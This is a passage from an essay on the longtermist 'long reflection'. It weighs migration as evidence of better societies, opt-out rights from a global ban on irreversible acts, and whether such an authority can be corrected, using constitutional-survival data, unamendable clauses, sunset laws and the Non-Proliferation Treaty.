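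A humanity-wide reflection could not take that advice, because it would already need an authority to enforce its ban. If the authority guaranteed only that nobody would physically stop people from leaving, the right to leave would mostly help those who had money and knew where to go. If it made sure that everyone was actually able to leave, it would have a reason to inspect what every school taught. A reasonable compromise would be a fund that paid travel and resettlement costs for anyone who asked. The fund would not tax poor communities or supervise their teaching, but it would not help children who never heard about it.

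### MacAskill on migration and population

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wants a world with many different cultures, arranged so that the morally better ones tend to spread. The usual ways cultures spread do not ensure this, because a society may have more children or grow richer faster than its neighbours without being any better. But he thinks that if people choose to migrate from one society to another, this gives us at least some evidence that the second is better for those who moved.

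He therefore favours "fairly free migration", which Reason connects to his wider interest in political experiments. He also suggests charter cities, which would have their own laws and could try different institutions. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) objects to using places where people live as laboratories for "almost every social structure we can imagine". It argues that such variety is unlikely to emerge on its own, so somebody would have to impose it, and doubts that imposing it is compatible with democracy.

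The objection is fair if planners assign people to an experiment, but weaker if adults move to a charter city knowing its rules and can afford to go home. A charter city falls between what Popper called piecemeal and utopian social engineering. Its founders redesign many institutions at once, so they may not be able to tell which one caused a failure, but the failure affects only one city.

MacAskill also worries that one culture could become strong enough to conquer the others. He suggests preventing this might require international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, and compares them to the antitrust rules that stop a company from dominating its market.

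One critic of the long reflection replied that such a cap would block the migration that is supposed to show which societies are better. Once the most attractive country was full, nobody else could move there. The critic thought the United States and its close allies might already be strong enough to conquer the world. If so, the rule could require the United States to stop immigration at once. People might also rush to enter any country approaching its limit. If a country grew through births instead, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the cap without atrocities.

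The American example doesn't quite fit a limit on population. India and China each have about four times as many people as the United States, so a cap would probably affect them first, and more people leave both countries than move there. The objection works much better against a limit on power. Rich, well-governed countries tend to be powerful, and they attract migrants, so a limit on power would close the borders that matter most to MacAskill's test.

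A cap would leave some evidence of where people want to live, because they could still apply. The American visa lottery has in some years drawn more than ten million entries for about 55,000 visas, and nearly all of the entrants stay at home. But filling in a form is weaker evidence than moving, and being on a long waiting list does not help anyone escape a bad government.

The critic also noted that antitrust law forbids certain unfair ways of becoming a monopoly, and some conduct afterwards, but not being a monopoly. The equivalent rule for countries would forbid conquest but let them grow by attracting people. MacAskill could accept this and still limit the danger by restricting armies and weapons directly, which would leave migrants free to go where they liked.

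Even unrestricted migration can be a misleading guide to which society is better. In another of the critic's examples, one society raises many children, while a second has none and is slightly more pleasant for that reason. People move from the first to the second, so the second looks better, although it would die out without the first. Migration shows where people would rather live given what everyone else is doing, but not whether the whole world could live that way, which is one of the main things a long reflection would have to find out.

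### Leaving a society and leaving the ban

Kevin Kelly, the futurist whose protopianism MacAskill discusses, favours a world government. In *The Need for World Government* (The Technium), he asks where people would go to opt out of it, and admits that he has no answer. A ban on irreversible acts raises the same question even if many independent governments enforce it. Someone who moved from a strict society to a relaxed one, or from a religious society to a secular one, would still be subject to the ban.

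In Nozick's framework, too, people can choose their association but not what Bader calls their meta-association, the framework within which other associations operate. Any framework unavoidably imposes its ideals on those who would have preferred a different one, because everyone can live in a community they like, but they cannot all have their way about how other people's communities are run.

A defender of the ban might justify this by drawing on Nozick's treatment of imperialists, who want to force others to live by their ideals. Bader explains that Nozick's framework lets imperialists form a community and govern it by their own principles, but does not let them impose those principles on anyone else. Similarly, a community could spend centuries planning to fill the galaxy with its descendants, teach its children that this was humanity's purpose, and try to convert everyone else, but it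 could not launch any ships.

The comparison depends on the claim that launching the ships would impose something on others. When a family leaves a village, the other villagers can go on living as they did. But a group that opted out of the ban to release a self-copying probe, or to build a superintelligence it could not control, might determine the future of everyone who had stayed. A right to opt out would then let each group choose for all the others.

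That power would also tend to go to whoever was most mistaken. Suppose an act would be a disaster, and each of a hundred groups has a 95 per cent chance of recognising this. If their errors are independent, the chance that all hundred hold back is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent.

Leaving Earth is the obvious way to escape a planet-wide authority, but it may also be forbidden during the reflection. Prospect recounts MacAskill's point that a Roman could not easily send information to Han China, whereas ideas now travel quickly between continents. Distant settlers would be similarly isolated, which would protect them from everyone else's errors but also cut them off from everyone else's criticism.

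By Otsuka's standard, the authority also could not treat people's continued presence on Earth as consent to the ban, since they would have nowhere else to go. It could not learn from departures either, because there would be none. If the ban was a mistake, people could show this only through what Hirschman called voice.

### Three designs

A long reflection could combine a ban with different rights to leave. The table shows what people could do under three designs.

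| Design | Move to another society? | Ignore the deliberation? | Leave Earth to settle elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit between societies only | Yes | No | No |
| Opt-out from the deliberation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Departure under enforceable conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if others could still stop a breach |

If people could move between societies but not leave the reflection itself, every society would have to take part in it, perhaps by teaching children about rival views and letting outsiders come and argue. This arrangement would protect people from bad local rulers and produce the comparisons MacAskill wants. Compulsory teaching would also make the right to leave more useful to the girl who had never been to school. But the arrangement would not help people who believed the reflection itself was wrong, because every society they could move to would make the same demands.

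An opt-out from the deliberation would let such people ignore the debate as long as they committed no forbidden act. This would protect freedom of conscience, as Kukathas would want, and reduce the resistance that Schliesser expects. It would also give everyone else a community outside the debate to compare themselves with. If billions of people debated with one another for centuries, they might all drift in the same direction without noticing, and the comparison could help reveal this.

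The Amish, a Christian group, already have a partial opt-out from modern life. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to end their children's schooling after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the Court should also have considered what the children wanted. An opt-out from the long reflection would raise the same problem, because parents who ignored the debate could leave their children unable to join it.

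People who opted out would still have to live with whatever everyone else decided, so they should keep their vote on any irreversible choice, even if they never attended a debate about it.

A group could be allowed to settle away from Earth if it accepted enforceable conditions. It might have to keep an elected government, admit inspectors, let anyone return, and build no ships for further settlement. People could then still learn by experiment, including about questions they cannot answer on Earth. Ord mainly wants to delay spreading through the galaxy, so he could probably accept a settlement on Mars.

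The conditions are enforceable only if others can respond to a breach before it becomes irreversible. News from Mars reaches Earth within about 22 minutes, and a ship takes roughly six to nine months to get there, though the planets are well placed for the trip only about every 26 months. News of a breach at even the nearest star would take more than four years to arrive. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would then take another 42 years to get there, giving the settlers nearly half a century to build more ships and leave.

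The authority could try to build the limits into the expedition, for example by sending settlers without the machinery to make another starship. But their descendants could probably build that machinery, just as someone could remove the nutrient safeguard from a mirror bacterium. The authority can therefore enforce the limits only on settlers who stay within the solar system, at least until somebody finds a better way to hold distant settlers to a promise.

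Even on Mars, the design would protect experiments better than refugees. A settlement there would long need medicines, spare parts and replacement machines from Earth, and the authority could enforce the conditions by threatening to withhold them. It could use the same threat to silence the settlers or demand that they return a dissident. The settlement would become a real refuge only once it could survive without Earth, and by then its promises would be much harder to enforce.

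## Whether the authority that prevents lock-in can itself be corrected

Most people could not escape a worldwide ban, so if it was a mistake they would have to get it changed. A ban that is easy to repeal is unlikely to last for centuries, but one that nobody can repeal is itself a form of lock-in. Ord wants such commitments to be very difficult, but not impossible, to overturn, which assumes that a workable middle ground exists. His critics doubt that it does. Stocker expected a long pause to collapse, and Hanson feared that a minority's veto could make it permanent.

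The central question in this dispute is whether the authority that prevents lock-in can itself be corrected. People who value error correction as highly as Popper did could take either side, because the answer depends on how institutions behave over long periods.

### What a workable middle requires

Suppose governments review a ban once a decade but cannot tell whether it is still justified or has become a mistake. They are then equally likely to repeal it in either case. If the chance of repeal at each review is 1 per cent, the ban has a 74 per cent chance of lasting three centuries, compared with 4 per cent if the chance of repeal is 10 per cent.

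A workable middle course therefore needs *b* to be much larger than *a*. If people are fairly good judges, a vote might have a 10 per cent chance of repealing a justified ban (*a*) and a 60 per cent chance of repealing a mistaken one (*b*). A justified ban would still almost certainly be repealed within three centuries. But if repeal also needed a second, independent vote a few years later, *a* would drop to 1 per cent and *b* to 36 per cent. A justified ban would then have a 74 per cent chance of lasting three centuries, and a mistaken one would have an 89 per cent chance of ending within fifty years.

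These numbers are invented, and real votes are not independent, because the same parties and newspapers influence both. Wrongly keeping a ban is also easier to correct than wrongly repealing one. People can repeal the ban at the next review, though some will have suffered from it in the meantime, but if they wrongly repeal it, somebody may commit the irreversible act before they can restore it.

### How long constitutions last

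National constitutions provide the largest body of evidence, because their drafters also wanted to bind later generations. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced the constitutional history of independent states from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 constitutions it counted, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, which left 192 in force. It classed a change as an amendment if it followed the constitution's own amendment procedure, and as a replacement if it did not.

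They then fitted a survival model, the method medical researchers use to estimate life expectancy when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The model estimates the chance that a constitution of a given age will stop being in force that year, and how this chance varies with wars, coups and features of its text.

The average constitution lasted 17 years, and only 19 per cent lasted at least fifty. In The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert gives the average for democracies as 43 years. Sweden kept one constitution for 165 years before replacing it in 1974, but even that is shorter than the "centuries" Ord has in mind.

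Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend, which is their finding most relevant to the long reflection. They measured ease of amendment by estimating, from each constitution's procedures, how often people would amend it in otherwise average conditions. They did not simply count amendments because the pressures that lead a country to amend its constitution may also lead it to replace it. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was a standard deviation harder. If the same odds applied to every later half-century, the flexible constitution would have a 24 per cent chance of lasting two hundred years and the rigid one about a 1 in 3,500 chance. These estimates may be too low, because constitutions seem to become safer after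 about fifty years.

Elkins and colleagues explain the result by what rulers want. A president who finds the constitution inconvenient will amend it if he can, and may discard it if amendment isn't possible. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937.

This supports Ord's preference for rules that people can change, but a flexible constitution can outlast particular rules in it. More recent presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia kept their constitutions but amended them to remove the limits on their own re-election. A flexible world treaty might likewise last for centuries because its members removed each ban as soon as somebody powerful wanted to break it. However, most amendments leave the rest of the constitution alone. Across 92 features, the correlation between constitutions before and after amendment was 0.98, compared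 with 0.53 between constitutions and their replacements.

The paper gives Mexico as an example of a term limit that held. The 1917 constitution allows presidents only one term, and the paper attributes their compliance to the constitution's great legitimacy. But Congress loosened the rule in 1927 so that Álvaro Obregón could return to office, and restored it in 1933, after his assassination.

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton, two of this study's three authors, concluded that formal amendment rules matter less than this study suggests. They found that a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution, predicts change better than the rule does. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes an earlier ranking in which the German and US constitutions tied among the hardest to amend.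 Yet since 1949 Germany has amended its constitution more than sixty times, and the United States six times. A new worldwide authority would have no previous constitution, so its designers could only guess how hard their amendment rule would be to use.

Amendment can also become harder without anyone changing the rule. Lepore (2024), in *The Philosophy of Amendment*, argues that the US Constitution has been effectively unamendable since 1971. She blames political polarization and the rise of originalism, the view that judges should apply the text's original meaning. If humanity split into two hostile blocs, Ord's large supermajority requirement could similarly give one of them a veto.

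Norway's constitution comes closest to the middle that Ord needs. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted a hundred years, according to The Local, and Norway's has lasted more than two hundred. Ginsburg and Melton attribute its long life to how easy it is to amend. The process is still slow, because legislators cannot vote on a proposed amendment until after the next general election. Voters can replace them before that vote, so the delay works much like the second vote in the example above.

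### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions make a few rules unamendable. Article 79(3) of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) bars any majority from abolishing the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which protect human dignity and make Germany a democratic federal state whose authority comes from the people. It also protects the federal states and their part in making laws. Legislators can change nearly everything else by a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

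Germany has remained a democracy, but no government has seriously tried to abolish what the clause protects, so it is hard to say how much the clause contributed. Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019), in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?*, note that Germany's Constitutional Court has never declared a constitutional provision unconstitutional. In 1970, with three judges dissenting, the court read Article 79(3) narrowly and upheld an amendment that let officials tap telephones without court review. The ruling shows that judges can loosen even an unamendable rule by how they interpret it.

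Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether that constitution could drop the protected principles. Germany's example is still encouraging for defenders of the long reflection because it shows that a country can entrench the means of revision while continually revising everything else.

Honduras tried a harsher version in its 1982 constitution, which limited presidents to a single four-year term and prohibited any amendment of that limit (Landau 2015, *Honduras*). Officials who tried to change the limit would lose their posts and be barred from office for ten years. Under the penal code, anyone who promoted presidential re-election could go to prison.

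In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a non-binding vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said he wanted to stay in power, though he never said so. Soldiers forced him onto a plane to Costa Rica. Congress, which had no power to impeach him, declared that he had forfeited his office by breaking the rule and made its own leader president.

In 2012 Congress replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, again without the legal power to do so. In April 2015 the chamber struck down the term limit at the request of a former president and fifteen legislators from the ruling National Party. It held that the limit violated freedom of speech and voters' freedom of choice. *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* explains that the judges then held that the unamendable clause had nothing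 left to protect, because they had already removed the limit. President Juan Orlando Hernández ran for a second term in 2017, and ConstitutionNet reported lethal violence after the disputed election.

The Honduran rule was too rigid because its critics could not lawfully campaign against it, yet it was still too weak to restrain a party that controlled both Congress and the court. An authority that punished people for arguing against its bans would be too rigid in the same way.

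In 2009 Niger's constitutional court likewise tried to defend an unamendable limit on presidential terms. Landau and his co-authors report that the court ruled against a referendum to give the president three more years. The president dissolved the court and held the referendum anyway, and soldiers overthrew him in 2010. Making a rule unamendable did not protect it from people who controlled the courts or were willing to ignore them.

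### Whether temporary powers expire

The sunset clauses that Williams favoured seem to solve the problem of rigidity, because a law lapses unless legislators keep renewing it. There is little research on how often such laws lapse. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found a "dearth of empirical studies" of temporary laws. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) also describe sunset clauses as rarely studied, and argue that they work only if legislators draft them well and hold a substantive review.

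Evidence from individual cases is mixed. According to PeaceRep's *COVID-19, Emergency Legislation, and Sunset Clauses*, most provisions of Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 were set to expire after two years, with possible six-month extensions and a parliamentary review every six months. Parliament kept the act in force at each review, but most of the remaining temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022.

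Anti-terrorism powers have been harder to end. After the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, the British Parliament passed an act that would expire in six months. It then renewed or re-enacted the powers for a quarter of a century before replacing them with a permanent law. The US Congress put expiry dates on sixteen sections of the Patriot Act in 2001 and made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It let the other two lapse in 2020.

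The danger of lock-in is more like that of terrorism than that of a pandemic, because people can't see when it has passed. Officials could always say, possibly correctly, that the next decade might be the dangerous one.

Review can also become a formality. A 1976 American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending it sooner. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. For the law's first forty years, neither chamber held the required meetings.

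Sunset reviews of ordinary agencies look more useful. In American states, they usually happen every four to twelve years, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States*, and staff or auditors recommend closing the agency, changing it or leaving it as it is. The Mercatus Center, which published the study, describes the review as a bargaining tool. An agency that needs legislators' votes to survive has a reason to listen to them, even if they rarely close an agency.

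An arrangement can last a long time even if it must be renewed regularly. Since 1689, an English, and later British, army has needed Parliament's consent in peacetime. Parliament has given that consent for limited periods, at first a year and now five, with a gap of a few years around 1700. Britain still has an army, which is good evidence that a rule can last for centuries without being entrenched. But few people stood to gain much by abolishing the army, while a ban on something profitable would have determined opponents at every renewal.

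### From one country to the whole world

When a national constitution fails, people usually write another, and Brazil has had seven. If a worldwide ban failed for even a year, somebody might commit the irreversible act it was meant to prevent, so the ban would need a better record than any nation has achieved. National experience is also too short to test whether that is possible, since even the oldest constitutions in the data are little more than two hundred years old.

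Other countries can also observe a national failure and respond to it. After the coup in Honduras, the Organization of American States suspended the country for two years, and Honduras lost a good deal of foreign aid. These measures did not restore Zelaya, but they penalized the coup. If a world authority failed, there would be no outside countries to observe the failure or respond to it.

The way people enforce constitutions carries over better. Elkins and his co-authors point out that no outside power makes a president obey a constitution. Citizens or other politicians have to resist together, and each is afraid of resisting alone. A clear text helps because everyone can recognise a violation and expect others to recognise it too. Governments that wanted to restrain a world authority would face the same problem. If a treaty banned only the creation of mirror bacteria and its inspectors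 closed a laboratory making vaccines, every government could see that the inspectors had exceeded their powers.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is probably the best worldwide test. It took effect in 1970 for a term of twenty-five years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and countries without nuclear weapons gave up much of their leverage over the five recognised nuclear powers, which had promised to pursue disarmament. Critics of the long reflection would expect a temporary restraint to become permanent in this way. Yet the treaty is also easy to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

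### Design choices

The Honduran and German cases suggest entrenching the procedures for changing a ban, but not the ban itself or the values behind it. Those procedures would include regular votes, publication of the evidence, and the right to campaign for repeal. *America's Amoral Constitution* describes a weaker arrangement, in which the US Constitution requires people to follow its procedures but lets them change any principle. The article describes this as a source of popular legitimacy but also a threat to liberal democracy, because people could lawfully vote the procedures away, which Germany's clause is meant to prevent.

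Scheduled review needs a rule for what happens if governments cannot agree. That rule could differ for the ban and its enforcers. The ban would continue unless governments voted twice to end it, while the inspectors' budget and powers would lapse unless governments renewed them. A deadlock would then leave the ban in place but shrink the body that enforced it. But an unenforced ban gives little protection against an act that somebody needs to commit only once.

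The people who enforce the ban should not also decide which acts are on the list. In 2009 the Honduran Congress interpreted the rule, punished the president for breaking it, and gave his job to its own leader. If the roles were separate, inspectors could report new dangers but not add acts to the list. It should also be harder for governments to widen the inspectors' powers than to narrow them, because a body that can easily obtain new powers can grow without breaking its rules.

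Finally, governments should be able to dismiss the heads of the authority by majority vote, without having to prove misconduct. Popper's test for any ruler is whether they can be removed. Dismissing the heads would achieve little if the staff were irreplaceable, as Mill said Russian officials were, so member states would need their own trained inspectors who could take over.

### Three specimens

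These choices help some arrangements much more than others.

| Arrangement | Who can change it? | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a short list of banned acts | Member governments, which can also leave | A member leaves or cheats, then commits a banned act |
| World agency with discretion over what to ban | Member governments, at each renewal | Its powers grow and nobody can judge its record |
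| General pause that ends only by consensus | All governments acting together | One government keeps it going, or a strong one breaks it |

A treaty that bans a short list of acts is the easiest to correct. Governments can remove an act from the list without dismantling anything else, and they keep their own armies and courts. But a member can leave when it stands to gain by doing so. A longer notice period would help if it gave the others time to respond, though a government prepared to commit an irreversible act might not wait it out. This kind of treaty would therefore suit mirror bacteria better than superintelligence, which would give members more reason to leave.

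A world agency with discretion could respond faster to new dangers. But Popper wanted voters to judge a government by its results, and this agency's would be very hard to judge. If no lock-in occurred, its officials could take the credit, and nobody could show what would have happened without them. The agency would also hold much of the evidence about near misses, and might have good reason to keep it secret. In the terms used earlier, *b* would be low because governments would rarely learn that a restriction was mistaken. Periodic renewal would give governments some leverage, but they would be voting largely on the agency's own account of the danger.

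The general pause makes *a* tiny by making *b* tiny as well. Suppose the pause has become a mistake, and each of 190 governments independently has a 99 per cent chance of voting to end it. The chance that all of them vote to end it is about 15 per cent. A government that benefited from the pause would have a strong reason to vote against ending it.

Constitutional history suggests that such a rigid arrangement would eventually break, which counts somewhat against Hanson's fear of permanence. But rigid constitutions usually break because somebody has the force to discard them, and whoever wins may not support an open society. If the enforcing authority held all the important weapons, nobody could break the pause, and Hanson's fear would be well founded. So *q*, the chance that a pause becomes a permanent regime, depends heavily on whether governments keep enough power of their own to end the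 pause.

Defenders could remove the veto by replacing consensus with two majority votes, one before and one after a general election. But they would then have to win majorities for the pause in every generation, about five hundred times over MacAskill's ten thousand years.
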